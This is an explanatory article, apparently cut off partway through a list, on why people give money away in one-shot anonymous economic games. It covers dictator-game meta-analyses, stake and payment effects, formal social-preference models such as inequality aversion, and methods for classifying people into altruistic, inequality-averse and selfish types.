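# Why people give money away in one-shot anonymous games: social preferences and the rival explanations

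## What do people do when they can keep the money and nobody will know?

In an experiment called the dictator game, one person, the dictator, divides a sum of money with a second person, the recipient, who has no say in the result. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler introduced it in 1986, and economists and psychologists have since run it hundreds of times. A dictator who cared only about money would keep all of it, but most give some away, even to a stranger they will never meet. The usual explanation is that people have social preferences, meaning they care how much money the other person gets. Other researchers attribute the giving to the pleasure of giving, a wish to look good, social rules, private moral standards, habit, mistakes, or eagerness to please the experimenter.

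In a typical version of the game, a participant sits at a computer, in a university laboratory or at home, and reads that the experimenter has matched her at random with another participant. Neither will find out who the other is. She has $10 and the other person has nothing. She can send any part of the $10, or none of it. If she sends $3, her payoff (the money a player takes home from the game) is $7 and the stranger's is $3. The recipient can't refuse the money or reply, and the two never play again.

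Ten dollars is a normal sum in these experiments. In *Investigating the effects of single-dose intranasal testosterone on economic preferences*, Dreber, Johannesson and colleagues (2025) used it in a trial of 1,000 men and found no sign that testosterone changed how much they gave. Experimenters also usually check that people understand the rules. In *High Incentives without High Cost*, Hopp gave participants in a German online version two practice problems about dividing the money and turned away the 14% who still got them wrong on the second try.

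### The other games

Much of the evidence on unselfish behaviour comes from four other games. In each, the relevant choice is one that costs a player money and can't bring any back.

- In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a split of a sum and a responder accepts or rejects it. If the responder rejects, both get nothing. Rejecting a positive offer can't pay: a responder who turns down $2 out of $10 loses $2 in order to cost the proposer $8. A generous offer can pay, because it makes rejection less likely.
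- In the trust game, the first player can send money to the second, and the experimenter multiplies whatever she sends, often by three. The second player then decides how much to send back. Sending money back can't pay, whereas the first player's transfer will pay if the second player returns enough.
- In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate. Suppose each has $5 and can keep it or pass it on, and the experimenter doubles whatever they pass. If both pass, each ends with $10; if both keep, each ends with $5; if only one passes, she gets nothing and the other gets $15. Passing can't pay for either player, since keeping earns $5 more whatever the other one does.
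- In the public goods game, every member of a group can put money into a common pot, which the experimenter enlarges and shares out equally. With four players and a pot that doubles, each dollar contributed creates $2 for the group but returns only 50 cents to the contributor. So contributing can't pay for anyone, although all four do best if all contribute.

In games like these, experimenters can also add an onlooker who can spend some of her own money to reduce the payoff of a player who treated another badly. Like giving, this can't earn her any money, so researchers here use "unselfish behaviour" to cover punishing unfairness as well as giving.

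The dictator game is the simplest of these games because it has only one decision. Comparing it with the ultimatum game gives a rough idea of how much strategy matters. In *Social Preferences*, a review of three decades of such experiments, Fehr and Charness (2023) put the responder's average share in the ultimatum game at roughly 40% of the sum and the average gift in the dictator game at around 20%. A good part of the proposer's generosity therefore looks like caution, which can't explain the dictator's gift.

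### Why strangers, and why only once

Outside the laboratory, being kind can serve a person's own long-run interests. Someone who covers a colleague's shift may expect the favour back, want a reputation for being helpful, or fear what people will say if she refuses. Her kindness is therefore weak evidence that she cares about the colleague.

One-shot anonymous play takes these reasons away. One-shot means that the players meet once, so there is no later round in which anyone could repay a gift or take revenge for a mean one. Anonymous means that the players never learn who the other is, so nobody's reputation follows them out of the room. In the dictator game the recipient can't punish within the game either. If people still give, repayment, reputation and punishment can't be what they correctly expect to gain. (They might still expect it wrongly, or act from a habit that they formed where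 such things do matter.)

Fehr and Charness describe anonymity as a conservative strategy and concede that it may remove some of what matters in real social relations. The experimenter may still be able to link each choice to a person, and a dictator may care what the experimenter thinks of her. Double-blind experiments prevent the experimenter from making that link, with mixed effects on giving.

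### How much people give

The standard summary is Christoph Engel's *Dictator games: a meta study* (2011), which pooled 131 studies from the years up to 2010. The average dictator gave away 28.35% of the sum. Individual dictators were far apart:

| Gift | Share of dictators |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 36% |
| Exactly half | 17% |
| Everything | 5% |
| Any other amount | about 42% |

So the average is a poor guide to what any one person does. More than a third give nothing, as the theory of pure self-interest predicts, and more than a fifth give half or all of the money.

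Engel's data contained errors. Grech, Nax and Soos (2022), in *Incentivization matters*, corrected ten of the averages and 286 standard errors (which measure each average's precision), and found that most of Engel's conclusions still held. According to FORRT's *Dictator games*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, Zhang and Ortmann (2014) had earlier reached a similar conclusion, except about games where dictators may also take money.

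Fehr and Charness put average giving at 20% and Engel puts it at 28%, most likely because they are averaging different things. The lower figure describes the plain game that Forsythe and colleagues made standard in 1994, in which nobody has earned the money and the recipient is an anonymous stranger. Engel included every variation that anyone had tried, and many of those raise giving. In the corrected data, according to Grech and colleagues, students gave about 12 percentage points less than other adults, other things equal. Recipients whom the experimenters presented as deserving, such as charities or people in need, received about 13 points more. Dictators who had earned the money gave about 17 points less, but average giving across all the variations still seems to be higher than in the plain game. *Taking games*, a later meta-analysis that also pools many designs, reports 27.5% for games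 of giving.

How experimenters assign the roles also matters a little. In the standard version, half the participants are dictators and the other half only receive. Grech and colleagues found that gifts were about 5 points lower when everyone was a dictator towards one person and a recipient from another. Gifts were also about 5 points lower when everyone made a dictator's decision and chance then picked which decisions counted, though the statistical evidence for this difference is weaker.

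### Does it matter how much money there is?

Dictators give a slightly smaller share when they have more money to divide, but the difference is small, which suggests that people don't give just because $3 is too little to care about. *Stake size effects in Ultimatum Game and Dictator Game offers* (Larney, Rotella and Barclay, 2019) pooled 18 comparisons between dictators with smaller and larger sums of real money. The shares they gave differed by 0.14 standard deviations, which is small next to the ordinary variation between people. In the ultimatum game, the size of the sum made almost no difference to offers.

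The "large" stakes in these dictator studies were not very large, with a median of $20. Gifts fell more in studies with a wider gap between the low and high stakes, and Larney and colleagues' trend line implies a drop of about 0.44 standard deviations for a hundredfold increase. One experiment in their collection, by Leibbrandt and colleagues in Bangladesh, raised the stake a hundredfold, to about 100 days' wages. Gifts fell by 1.1 standard deviations, but only 45 people took part, and a parallel version that presented the choice as taking money showed no fall.

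Two later experiments with more participants point in different directions:

- Brañas-Garza, Jorrat and colleagues (2021), in *Hyper-altruistic behavior vanishes with high stakes*, asked Spanish students to divide €5, €100 or €1,000. The average share given away was 48%, 26% and 22%. People who gave everything almost vanished at €1,000, down to 2%, yet only 18% gave nothing, and €1,000 was about a month's income for a Spaniard of their age.
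- Hopp had 708 Germans from low-income households divide €10 or €100, the larger sum being about a tenth of the average household's monthly income. They gave about 40% in both cases.

Both studies differ somewhat from the plain game at high stakes. The Spanish students were giving to a charity from a lottery prize they might never win, and it is surely easier to promise €220 that one doesn't have. Hopp paid out the decisions of only one dictator in five, so the €100 was worth €20 on average. The share given probably shrinks as the sum grows, though it is unclear how fast, and there is little sign that giving stops. Fehr and Charness cite unselfish behaviour of various kinds at stakes of up to $10,000.

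### Does the money have to be real?

Psychologists have often asked participants to imagine the money. Economists tend to object that people will overstate their generosity when giving costs them nothing. Earlier studies found conflicting results on whether this happens.

Brañas-Garza, Espín and Jorrat (2025), in *Paying £1(£5) or Nothing in Dictator Games*, compared real and hypothetical payments online with 1,195 people in Britain, who each divided £1. One group played for real money. In a second group one person in ten received the money, and in a third the payments were hypothetical. All three groups gave about 42% on average. The main difference was that answers varied less when the money was hypothetical, with more people at or near an equal split, which the experimenters had not expected.

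They then repeated the experiment with 308 people and £5. This time real money mattered:

| Payment, with £5 to divide | Average share given |
| --- | --- |
| Everyone paid | 31.4% |
| One in ten paid | 42.4% |
| Hypothetical | 41.1% |

They think £1 is too small to feel like money, so people treat it as they would an imaginary sum. That seems plausible, but the £1 data come from 2021 and the £5 data from 2025, and the £5 participants were about 12 years older on average. The comparison within the £5 experiment is more reliable because people were assigned to groups at random. It suggests that online experiments with small stakes overstate how much people give, and that paying only a few participants may do the same. Hopp's 40% could be too high for that reason.

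In a further experiment, the same team gave 299 people different instructions for an unpaid game and asked how likely it was that anyone would receive real money. Among those who read that the payments were "hypothetical", fewer than 30% were sure that no money was involved, and the average answer was a 30% chance. Only a blunt statement that the money was not real convinced most people. *Paying £1(£5) or nothing in dictator games* (2026), the journal version of the study, suggests that this confusion may be one reason why real and hypothetical games so often give similar results.

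### What "unselfish" means here

All these experiments measure money, and researchers call a choice unselfish when the chooser gives up money in a way that benefits someone else or punishes unfairness, whatever the motive. Suppose two dictators each send $3 to a stranger. One would like the stranger to be able to buy lunch. The other doesn't much care about the stranger but gives because she would feel like a miser if she kept everything. Both choices are unselfish by this definition, even though the second dictator gave for her own benefit.

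Fehr and Charness treat it as a sign of some form of social preference when people systematically depart from the choice that would earn them the most money. Under the rival explanations, such behavior doesn't have to reflect a social preference. A gift of $3 fits every motive in the table, and one person may well have several of them at once.

| Motive | What the giver wants |
| --- | --- |
| Social preferences | The other person to have more money, or the split to be fairer |
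| Warm glow | The satisfaction of giving, apart from what the recipient ends up with |
| Social image | To look generous to other people |
| Self-image | To go on thinking of herself as generous |
| Social norms | To do what others approve of, or what others do |
| Personal norms | To do what she believes is right, whatever others think |
| Habit | Nothing specific to this game; she acts as she would in daily life, where kindness often comes back |
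| Error | To do something else; she misread the rules or chose carelessly |
| Experimenter demand | To do what she guesses the experimenter is hoping for |

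## How do social preferences explain the giving?

Economists describe what a person wants with a utility function, a formula that assigns higher numbers to outcomes she wants more. If a dictator cares only about her own money, the number depends only on her own payoff. In the social-preference explanation, it also depends on the other person's payoff. A dictator may then rank keeping $8 and giving the stranger $2 above keeping all $10. She gives because she prefers the result, much as she might spend the $2 on a coffee.

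Stated this loosely, the idea fits any gift. It becomes testable once it is written as a formula, and economists have mostly used four, which appeared between 1999 and 2002. All four describe distributional preferences, meaning that a person cares only about who ends up with how much money. In the formulas below, U is the chooser's utility, x is her own payoff and y is the other person's.

### Disliking inequality

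The best-known formula comes from 1999. Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, assumed that some people dislike unequal outcomes, and that they mind having less than the other person at least as much as having more. With two players, the formula is:

U = x − α·max(y − x, 0) − β·max(x − y, 0)

The term max(y − x, 0) is the amount by which she is behind, and max(x − y, 0) is the amount by which she is ahead. Each is zero when it doesn't apply. α (alpha) measures how much each dollar of being behind bothers her, and β (beta) does the same for being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt required β to be at least 0, below 1, and no larger than α. Someone with a β of 1 would be willing to throw a dollar away just to be less far ahead, which they found implausible. In larger groups, the formula averages the gaps between the chooser and each of the others.

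When a dictator with $10 gives away one dollar, the gap between her and the recipient shrinks by two dollars. The smaller gap is worth 2β dollars to her and the gift costs her one, so she gives if β is above one half. The same calculation applies to each further dollar until they have equal amounts. She stops there because giving more would cost her money and leave her with less than the recipient.

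| Gift | Dictator, recipient | Utility if β = 0.4 | Utility if β = 0.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $0 | $10, $0 | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| $2 | $8, $2 | 5.6 | 4.4 |
| $5 | $5, $5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The first dictator keeps everything and the second gives half. Nobody gives $2, except perhaps someone whose β is exactly one half and who is indifferent between keeping the money and sharing it.

This is a serious problem, because many dictators give an amount between nothing and half. Fehr and Schmidt had estimated from other games that about 40% of people have a β above one half, so their formula predicts that 40% of dictators will give half and the other 60% will give nothing. In Forsythe and colleagues' experiment, about 20% gave half, 20% gave nothing and 60% gave an amount in between.

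They admitted that the data refute this prediction and suggested a curved version, in which each extra dollar of being ahead bothers a person more than the last. Suppose she loses one twenty-fourth of the square of the gap. Keeping everything is then worth 10 − 100/24, or about 5.8, to her. Giving $2 is worth 8 − 36/24, or 6.5, and giving half is worth 5. The $2 gift is her best choice because the first dollars she gives away reduce her loss from inequality the most.

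Bolton and Ockenfels published a similar model in 2000. As Fehr and Charness set it out, the formula is U = f(x, σ), where x is the chooser's own payoff and σ (sigma) is her share of all the money the players receive. The function f rises with x and, for any given x, is highest when σ is an equal share, which is one half with two players and one third with three. In a two-player game, the model is much like the curved version of Fehr and Schmidt's formula.

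The models differ when there are more than two players. Suppose a player gets $10 whatever happens, and two others get either $10 each or $18 and $2. In Bolton and Ockenfels's model, she doesn't care which, because her share is a third in both cases. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, she prefers the equal split, because the other outcome puts her behind one person and ahead of the other.

### Rejected offers and competitive markets

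Both pairs of economists also wanted to explain why responders in the ultimatum game often turn down low offers. A responder who simply liked other people to have money would never do this, but one who dislikes being behind might. If she accepts $2 out of $10, the proposer ends up $6 ahead of her, so her utility is 2 − 6α. If she rejects it, both get nothing and her utility is 0. So she rejects $2 if α is above one third and, by the same calculation, $3 if α is above three quarters, but she always accepts half.

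Markets seemed to show the opposite. When several people compete to make a deal, they often behave as if they cared only about money. Fehr and Schmidt describe two such experiments:

- Roth and colleagues had nine proposers compete in each of four countries, with a single responder who could take the best offer. Within five or six rounds the responder was getting essentially all the money.
- Güth, Marchand and Rullière had one proposer and several competing responders. By the fifth round, 71% of the responders were willing to accept an offer of nothing, and the average offer had fallen to 15% of the sum.

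Fehr and Schmidt showed that people who dislike inequality can act selfishly under competition without their preferences changing. Suppose a proposer offers 30 cents out of $10 to whichever of two responders will take it. A responder who hates inequality would like to reject. But if she expects the other responder to accept, the proposer will get $9.70 whatever she does, and rejecting would only lose her a chance at the 30 cents. So she accepts. In the ordinary ultimatum game, she is the only responder, so she can impose equality by rejecting the offer, which leaves both players with nothing.

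The model's main attraction was that it could explain why the same people give money away in one game, destroy it in a second and take whatever they can get in a third, without assuming that their preferences change.

### Helping someone who already has more

Charness and Rabin doubted that dislike of inequality was the right explanation. They pointed out that when a responder in the ultimatum game rejects a low offer, she makes the payoffs more equal and also punishes someone who treated her badly. The game can't show which of these she wanted. *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests*, their 2002 paper, reported 29 small games designed to separate such motives, with 467 participants in Barcelona and Berkeley.

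The most useful games for this purpose are those in which one person chooses between two outcomes and the other has done nothing to provoke or please her. The amounts are in laboratory money, and 100 units were worth $1 in Berkeley and about 70 cents in Barcelona.

| First option (self, other) | Second option (self, other) | Chose the second |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 400, 400 | 400, 750 | 69% (Berkeley) |
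| 400, 400 | 375, 750 | 50% (Berkeley), 48% (Barcelona) |
| 700, 200 | 600, 600 | 73% (Berkeley) |
| 600, 300 | 500, 700 | 33% (Barcelona) |
| 200, 800 | 0, 0 | 0% (Berkeley) |

The second row is the hardest for inequality aversion to explain. Someone who takes 375 for herself and 750 for the other person gives up money and ends up behind, which nobody should do under Fehr and Schmidt's formula. About half did, which in Berkeley meant paying 25 cents so that a stranger could have $3.50 more.

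Being behind still seems to matter. In both the third and fourth rows, the chooser can give up 100 so that the other person gains 400. 73% did this when it made the two equal, but only 33% did when it left the chooser with less than the other person. The two groups were in different countries, so the comparison isn't perfect, but the difference is large.

In the last row, none of 36 people destroyed a split of 200 for themselves and 800 for the other person, although responders in ultimatum games often reject such offers. When Charness and Rabin let the other player create the same choice by first turning down an equal split, only 9% to 12% destroyed the money. They accept that this makes the evidence on rejections weak. The comparison therefore doesn't settle whether ultimatum responders reject offers because they are angry at the proposer or because they mind the inequality itself.

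Their own proposal is that people want to help everyone and especially whoever has least. With two players, the formula is:

U = (1 − λ)·x + λ·(δ·min(x, y) + (1 − δ)·(x + y))

Here λ (lambda), between 0 and 1, measures how much she cares about the common good as opposed to her own payoff. The common good combines min(x, y), the payoff of whoever is worse off, with x + y, the total. δ (delta), also between 0 and 1, is the weight on the worse-off person's payoff. Someone with this utility function will help a richer person if the help is cheap enough, because helping raises the total.

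In the plain dictator game, the total is always $10, so only concern for the worse-off person can lead the dictator to give. While she is ahead, each dollar she gives lowers her utility by 1 − λ through her own payoff and raises it by λδ through the recipient's. She again gives either half or nothing, because the formula is made of straight lines.

Charness and Rabin also asked people in Barcelona to choose how to divide money between two others. In one small group of 24, about 54% preferred giving the others 750 and 375 over giving them 400 each. In another of 22, only 18% preferred giving 1,200 to one and nothing to the other over giving them 400 each. The chooser's own share is nearly the same in both unequal outcomes, so Bolton and Ockenfels's model gives little reason to expect this difference. People evidently care how others fare compared with one another.

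None of this disproves inequality aversion in general. Charness and Rabin note that Fehr and Schmidt needed only about 40% of people to be inequality averse, which Charness and Rabin's own results arguably allow. The choice of participants may also matter. Most of the Barcelona participants were studying economics or business, and according to Fehr and Charness, later work found that people who haven't studied economics care more about equality, relative to the total payoff, than economists do.

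### Why would anyone give exactly $2?

The fourth formula produces in-between gifts naturally. Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, borrowed it from the theory of how shoppers divide their spending between two goods. The goods in this case are money for oneself and money for the other person:

U = (a·xʳ + (1 − a)·yʳ)^(1/r)

The number a, between 0 and 1, is the weight on her own payoff. The number r, which is at most 1, describes how willing she is to trade one payoff against the other. If r is 1, she adds up the two weighted payoffs and doesn't mind if one person gets everything. The lower r is, the more she minds leaving either person with very little. When r is hugely negative, she cares only about the smaller payoff and always equalises the two. This form has a constant elasticity of substitution, which means that a 1% change in the price of giving always changes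 the ratio of the two payoffs by the same percentage.

A dictator whose a is 2/3 and whose r is 1/2 ranks outcomes in the same order as the simpler expression 2√x + √y. Because of the square roots, each extra dollar that either player gets matters less to her than the one before. Keeping all $10 scores 6.32, giving half scores 6.71, and giving $2 scores 7.07, the highest score possible.

If the experimenter doubles whatever she gives, each dollar for the stranger costs her only 50 cents, and her best gift rises to $3.33. She and the stranger then end up with $6.67 each. If the experimenter triples her gifts, she gives $4.29 and the stranger gets $12.86, about twice as much as she keeps. Under this formula, then, people can be willing to help someone who ends up with more than they do.

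A dictator who always equalises responds the other way. She gives $5 in the plain game but only $3.33 if the experimenter doubles her gifts, because that now makes the two payoffs equal. The linear Fehr-Schmidt formula implies the same $3.33 gift for anyone whose β is above one third. This threshold is lower than before because each dollar given now closes the gap by three dollars. A person who gives $3.33 when gifts are doubled might therefore have given $2, $5 or nothing in the plain game. An experimenter has to watch her choose at several prices of giving to find out what she wants.

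Larney and colleagues found that the share people give falls a little as the sum grows, so the formula, which implies a constant share, is only approximately right.

### Do people's choices fit any stable preference?

A formula that fits a single gift is easy to find. A stricter test is whether one set of preferences can account for all of a person's choices as the price of giving changes. Andreoni and Miller's test requires only that those choices don't contradict each other, and doesn't depend on any particular formula.

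A player could contradict herself across two of the decisions in the experiment. In each, she has 40 tokens, which she can hold or pass to a stranger. In the first, a token is worth 30 cents to her or 10 cents to the stranger. Suppose she passes them all, so she gets nothing and the stranger gets $4. In the second, the values are reversed, and she holds them all, so she gets $4 and the stranger gets nothing.

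In the first decision, she chose nothing for herself and $4 for the stranger, although she could have had $4.20 for herself and $2.60 for the stranger. Both of those amounts are higher than in her second choice, which was $4 for herself and nothing for the stranger. In making that second choice, she turned down $2.60 for herself and $4.20 for the stranger, which are both higher than in her first choice. No stable ranking in which more money for both people is better can produce this pair of choices. The generalized axiom of revealed preference (the GARP of the title) rules out such contradictions, including ones that run through a chain of several choices.

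The participants were 176 students in economics courses. Each made eight such decisions, or eleven in the last of the five sessions. Giving the stranger a dollar cost between 25 cents and $4. The experimenter then picked one decision at random and paid it out.

Only 18 of the 176 participants ever contradicted themselves, and only three did so more than trivially. To check whether the test was easy to pass, Andreoni and Miller simulated people who chose at random. About 78% of these contradicted themselves over eight decisions, and 95% did over eleven. In a harder comparison, they simulated people by mixing the real participants' answers, and most of these contradicted themselves too.

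On average, people also gave away more of their tokens when giving was cheaper:

| Cost of giving the other person $1 | Average share of tokens passed |
| --- | --- |
| $4 | 9% |
| $3 | 20% |
| $2 | 21% |
| $1 | 17% to 24% |
| 50 cents | 30% to 32% |
| 33 cents | 32% |
| 25 cents | 37% |

(The $4 and 25-cent decisions, and one of the $1 decisions, come only from the 34 people in the last session.)

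Andreoni and Miller then used these choices to predict behaviour elsewhere. The preferences they estimated implied that between 6% and 22% of choices in their earlier prisoner's dilemma experiment would be cooperative, and 20% were. Kariv and Markovits (2005), in *Individual Preferences for Giving*, varied the price of giving with a graphical version of the game that collected far more choices from each person. They also found that the ordinary theory of demand explains the choices very well, and that people's preferences differ widely.

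Most giving isn't random, so carelessness is unlikely to explain it, at least among economics students with calculators. The test is much less informative about motive, because a dictator who splits evenly because she thinks it is right also chooses consistently. She passes as easily as one who cares about the stranger.

The experiment also showed a limit of the constant-elasticity formula. The 34 people in the last session made five extra decisions in which they could only keep both payoffs or shrink them together. In one of these, a participant could get up to $1 while the other person got 13 times as much. Eight people gave up money in at least one of the decisions, mostly when they were behind. Fehr and Schmidt's formula can represent this, but neither the constant-elasticity formula nor Charness and Rabin's can, because in both of them more money for the other person never makes the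 chooser worse off.

### How much weight do people put on the other person's payoff?

Fehr and Schmidt's formula has an equivalent form that makes studies easier to compare:

U = (1 − w)·x + w·y

Here w is the weight the chooser puts on the other person's payoff. It equals β when she is ahead and −α when she is behind. A negative weight means that she would pay something to lower the other person's payoff. Two positive weights would correspond to Charness and Rabin's view, and two zeros to pure self-interest.

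Nunnari and Pozzi (2022), in *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates*, collected 289 estimates of these weights from 40 articles. Fehr and Charness report the results of a slightly larger version, with 297 estimates from 41 articles:

| Experiments | Weight when behind | Weight when ahead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | −0.53 | 0.33 |
| Dictator experiments | −0.27 | 0.39 |
| Games of strategy | −0.73 | 0.21 |

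The dictator experiments are the best guide to what people want when nobody can respond. In strategic games, the weight people put on the other player's payoff when they have less than that player probably also reflects a wish to punish, and people may see the other player as an opponent.

A weight of 0.39 means that a person who is ahead will give up $1 if the other person gains at least $1.58 or so. A weight of −0.27 means that a person who is behind will pay $1 to reduce the other's payoff by about $4.76. The average person therefore seems to be only mildly inequality averse. Someone with these weights would give nothing in the plain dictator game, where the recipient gains only $1 for each dollar given. The gifts must come from people whose weight is above average, or whose preferences are curved.

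The estimate for being behind is also less certain than the one for being ahead. In Nunnari and Pozzi's 2022 data, the median estimate from tasks without strategy was slightly positive, at about 0.07, although the average was negative. A minority of strongly negative estimates probably pulls the average down. This would fit Charness and Rabin's finding that many people are willing to help someone who is already ahead. The weight when ahead was clearly positive in tasks with and without strategy, even after Nunnari and Pozzi corrected for the possibility that journals prefer striking results.

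### What counts as a social preference?

Researchers disagree about how much the term "social preferences" covers, and this affects what can count as evidence against a social preference explanation. *Mathematical foundations of moral preferences* (Capraro and Perc, 2021) uses the term narrowly, for models in which utility depends only on the money that each available action brings to the people involved. All four formulas above are of this kind.

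Fehr and Charness use the term more broadly, for any preference in which another person's payoff enters the utility function, including through beliefs about what people intend or expect. This definition includes two further motives. One is reciprocity, a wish to be kind to people who have been kind and to hurt those who haven't. Charness and Rabin's full model includes reciprocity through a term that lowers the weight on the payoff of anyone who has misbehaved. The other is guilt aversion, a dislike of falling short of what others expected.

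The narrow version implies that if the payoffs are the same, the choice should be the same. Suppose a dictator prefers $8 for herself and $2 for the stranger to $10 for herself and nothing for the stranger. The experimenter might describe the $2 as a gift or as the stranger's own money that she chose not to take. The experimenter might also add an option that she doesn't use, such as taking money from the stranger. Neither change affects x or y, so the utility of each outcome stays the same and she should still prefer $8 and $2. If an experimenter randomly assigns people to two versions of a game that differ only in such ways, the two groups should behave alike, apart from chance. In several experiments, the groups have behaved differently.

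Andreoni and Miller anticipated this difficulty. They noted that wording and anonymity were already known to affect people's choices, and suggested that preferences over money might change with the features of the game. That would reconcile the theory with these effects, but it predicts nothing until someone specifies which features matter and how.

The broad version can explain more. In an ultimatum game, an option the proposer passed up can change how kind the offer looks, so a reciprocal responder may well treat the same $2 differently depending on what else the proposer could have offered. Reciprocity explains less in the dictator game, where the recipient has done nothing kind or unkind. Guilt aversion could still apply there if new wording or a new option changed what the dictator thought the recipient expected.

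## Which social preferences do people have, and how common is each?

An average weight of 0.39 on the payoff of someone who has less could come from a population of mildly generous people or from a mixture of very generous and selfish ones. To count the types, researchers need to see whether each person will pay to raise or lower a stranger's payoff, both when she is ahead and when she is behind. The plain dictator game isn't enough because the dictator can't pay to lower the recipient's payoff.

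### Sorting people with ten choices

Kerschbamer (2015), in *The geometry of distributional preferences and a non-parametric identification approach*, proposed a short procedure called the Equality Equivalence Test. In the version he ran, each participant made ten choices between two options. One option was always €10 for each person. In five of the choices, the other option gave the stranger €13, and the chooser's own payoff rose by a euro from one choice to the next:

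| Choice | Unequal option (self, other) | Equal option (self, other) | A purely selfish person takes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | €8, €13 | €10, €10 | Equal |
| 2 | €9, €13 | €10, €10 | Equal |
| 3 | €10, €13 | €10, €10 | Either |
| 4 | €11, €13 | €10, €10 | Unequal |
| 5 | €12, €13 | €10, €10 | Unequal |

Only the chooser's payoff from the unequal option changes, and it rises with every row, so a consistent person switches from equal to unequal at most once. Someone who already takes the unequal option in row 2 gives up €1 so that the stranger gets €3 more, while someone who still takes the equal option in row 4 gives up €1 so that the stranger gets €3 less.

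The remaining five choices are the same except that the stranger gets €7 in the unequal option, so the chooser is ahead whenever she takes it. Taking €10 each over €11 and €7 costs her €1 and gives the stranger €3 more. Taking €9 and €7 over €10 each costs her €1 and leaves the stranger €3 worse off. Her two switching points determine her type:

- A selfish person won't pay to change the stranger's payoff in either list.
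- An altruistic person pays to help in at least one list and never pays to hurt.
- An inequality-averse person pays to help when she is ahead and to hurt when she is behind.
- A spiteful or envious person pays to hurt in at least one list and never pays to help.

Who counts as selfish here depends on the prices. Someone who would pay 50 cents, but not €1, to give the stranger €3 counts as selfish. Nobody has to pay more than €2 to give the stranger €3, which would cost €3 in the plain dictator game. A person can therefore count as altruistic or inequality averse and still keep all the money as a dictator.

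Kerschbamer ran the test double-blind with 96 active participants at the University of Innsbruck and dropped four whose choices were inconsistent. Of the other 92, about 49% were selfish. The inequality-averse share was either 12% or 24%, depending on whether it includes people who preferred equality when it was free but wouldn't pay €1 for it.

The test assumes that a person's attitude to the stranger can change only when their payoffs are equal. Kerschbamer admits that someone might think it fair to have 20% more than another person but unfair to have 30% more, and the test has no category for such a person. Krawczyk and Le Lec modified the test to check this assumption in *How to elicit distributional preferences* and found that it generally holds.

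### How common is each type?

Fehr and Charness (2024) collected results from several versions of the test in a later text of their review. Students and the general public look very different:

| Sample | Altruistic | Inequality averse | Spiteful or envious | Selfish |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Students (five samples) | 28.0–49.7% | 6.7–11.9% | 1.8–9.8% | 28.7–58.3% |
| Denmark | 47.1% | 23.2% | 8.6% | 20.0% |
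| United States | 27.5% | 41.9% | 8.3% | 16.6% |
| Germany, 2016 | 13.4% | 64.8% | 14.0% | 5.0% |
| Germany, 2018 | 11.5% | 67.8% | 11.0% | 7.9% |

Every broad sample has fewer selfish people than any student sample, and at least about twice as many inequality-averse people. The gap between Denmark and Germany is also large, though it may partly reflect differences in how the researchers recruited people and presented the choices.

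Fehr and Charness add that altruism is more common among students (37% on average) than in the broad samples (19%). That comparison seems weak because the German panel appears twice and supplies about three quarters of the observations in the broad samples, and because the Danes were about as altruistic as the most altruistic students.

### Can the data choose the types?

Kerschbamer defined his types in advance, whereas Fehr, Epper and Senn (2023), in *The Fundamental Properties, Stability and Predictive Power of Distributional Preferences*, grouped people who made similar choices without defining the groups beforehand. Their participants, 1,731 Swiss adults, each did twelve tasks, choosing in each one among seven ways to divide money between themselves and a stranger. In one task the options ran from 850 points for the chooser and 550 for the stranger, through 750 each, to 650 for the chooser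 and 950 for the stranger. Forty points were worth one Swiss franc. Other tasks let the chooser pay to reduce the stranger's payoff.

They scored each choice from 0 to 1, with 1 for the option that earned the chooser the most, so each person became a list of twelve numbers. An algorithm called Dirichlet process means then sorted the lists:

1. It starts with everyone in a single group, whose centre is the average list.
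2. It measures how far each person is from the nearest centre. Anyone beyond a set distance starts a new group, and everyone else joins the nearest one.
3. It recalculates each centre as the average of the group's members, then repeats the second step until the groups settle.

The researchers choose the distance, so they still influence the number of groups. Fehr and colleagues chose three groups because moving from two to three improved the fit substantially and adding more improved it little. With only two, the algorithm put selfish people together with inequality-averse people in one data set and with altruists in another. When they allowed four or five, the extra groups held fewer than 2% of people in three of the four data sets.

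The three groups were altruistic, inequality averse and mainly selfish. Fehr and Charness report the shares for two of the Swiss samples, along with a Danish study that used the same method:

| Sample | Altruistic | Inequality averse | Mainly selfish |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Denmark | 30.2% | 37.3% | 32.5% |
| Switzerland, 2017 | 34.4% | 50.8% | 14.8% |
| Switzerland, 2020 | 30.5% | 45.5% | 24.0% |

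Clustering put 32.5% of people in Denmark in the selfish group, compared with 20% under the Equality Equivalence Test. The samples differed, and so did the definitions, since the cluster includes people who were selfish in most of their choices rather than all of them. The shares are therefore approximate, but both methods show that most people outside universities will pay something to change a stranger's payoff.

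Fehr and colleagues could predict a person's exact choice in further tasks between 66.5% and 72.5% of the time, knowing only which group the person belonged to. Fitting a separate formula to each person did not improve the predictions overall.

Like Andreoni and Miller's consistency test, this is good evidence that people choose in regular ways, but it doesn't show why. Both methods sort people by the payoffs they choose, on the assumption that payoffs are the motive, so someone who splits equally because she believes it is right is grouped with someone who can't bear a stranger getting more than she does. Kerschbamer says that his test rests on this assumption, and he recommends neutral wording and a passive recipient to keep other influences out. Some people who look generous in such tasks may give less once they have an excuse to keep the money.

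### Do people stay the same type?

The German shares changed little between 2016 and 2018. Fehr and colleagues surveyed 467 of their Swiss participants in both 2017 and 2020 and found the same three groups in similar proportions. However, individuals could have switched groups without changing the proportions. Kerschbamer cites an experiment by Balafoutas and colleagues that tested the same people in two consecutive weeks and found that their types were remarkably stable, but this doesn't show whether individuals keep the same type over three years.

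Epper, Fehr and co-authors found that these measures also relate to charitable giving. People who more strongly disliked being ahead of others were more generous to charity, and those who more strongly disliked being behind were less generous, according to a 2024 press release from idw, a German science news service.

### Why do students look more selfish?

Epper, Senn and Fehr (2024), in *The Missing Type*, used twelve such tasks to compare 65 students in Zurich with 815 Swiss adults. About 55% of the students were mainly selfish and 41% were altruistic. No inequality-averse group appeared among the students, although 51% of the general population belonged to one. Only one student usually chose equality when it meant lowering both people's payoffs. Epper and colleagues would have expected at least 20 to 30 such students if the students had resembled the public.

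They looked at three possible reasons:

- Age mattered most. The average dislike of being behind (α in Fehr and Schmidt's formula) was about three times as high among people of 65 and over as among those aged 18 to 25.
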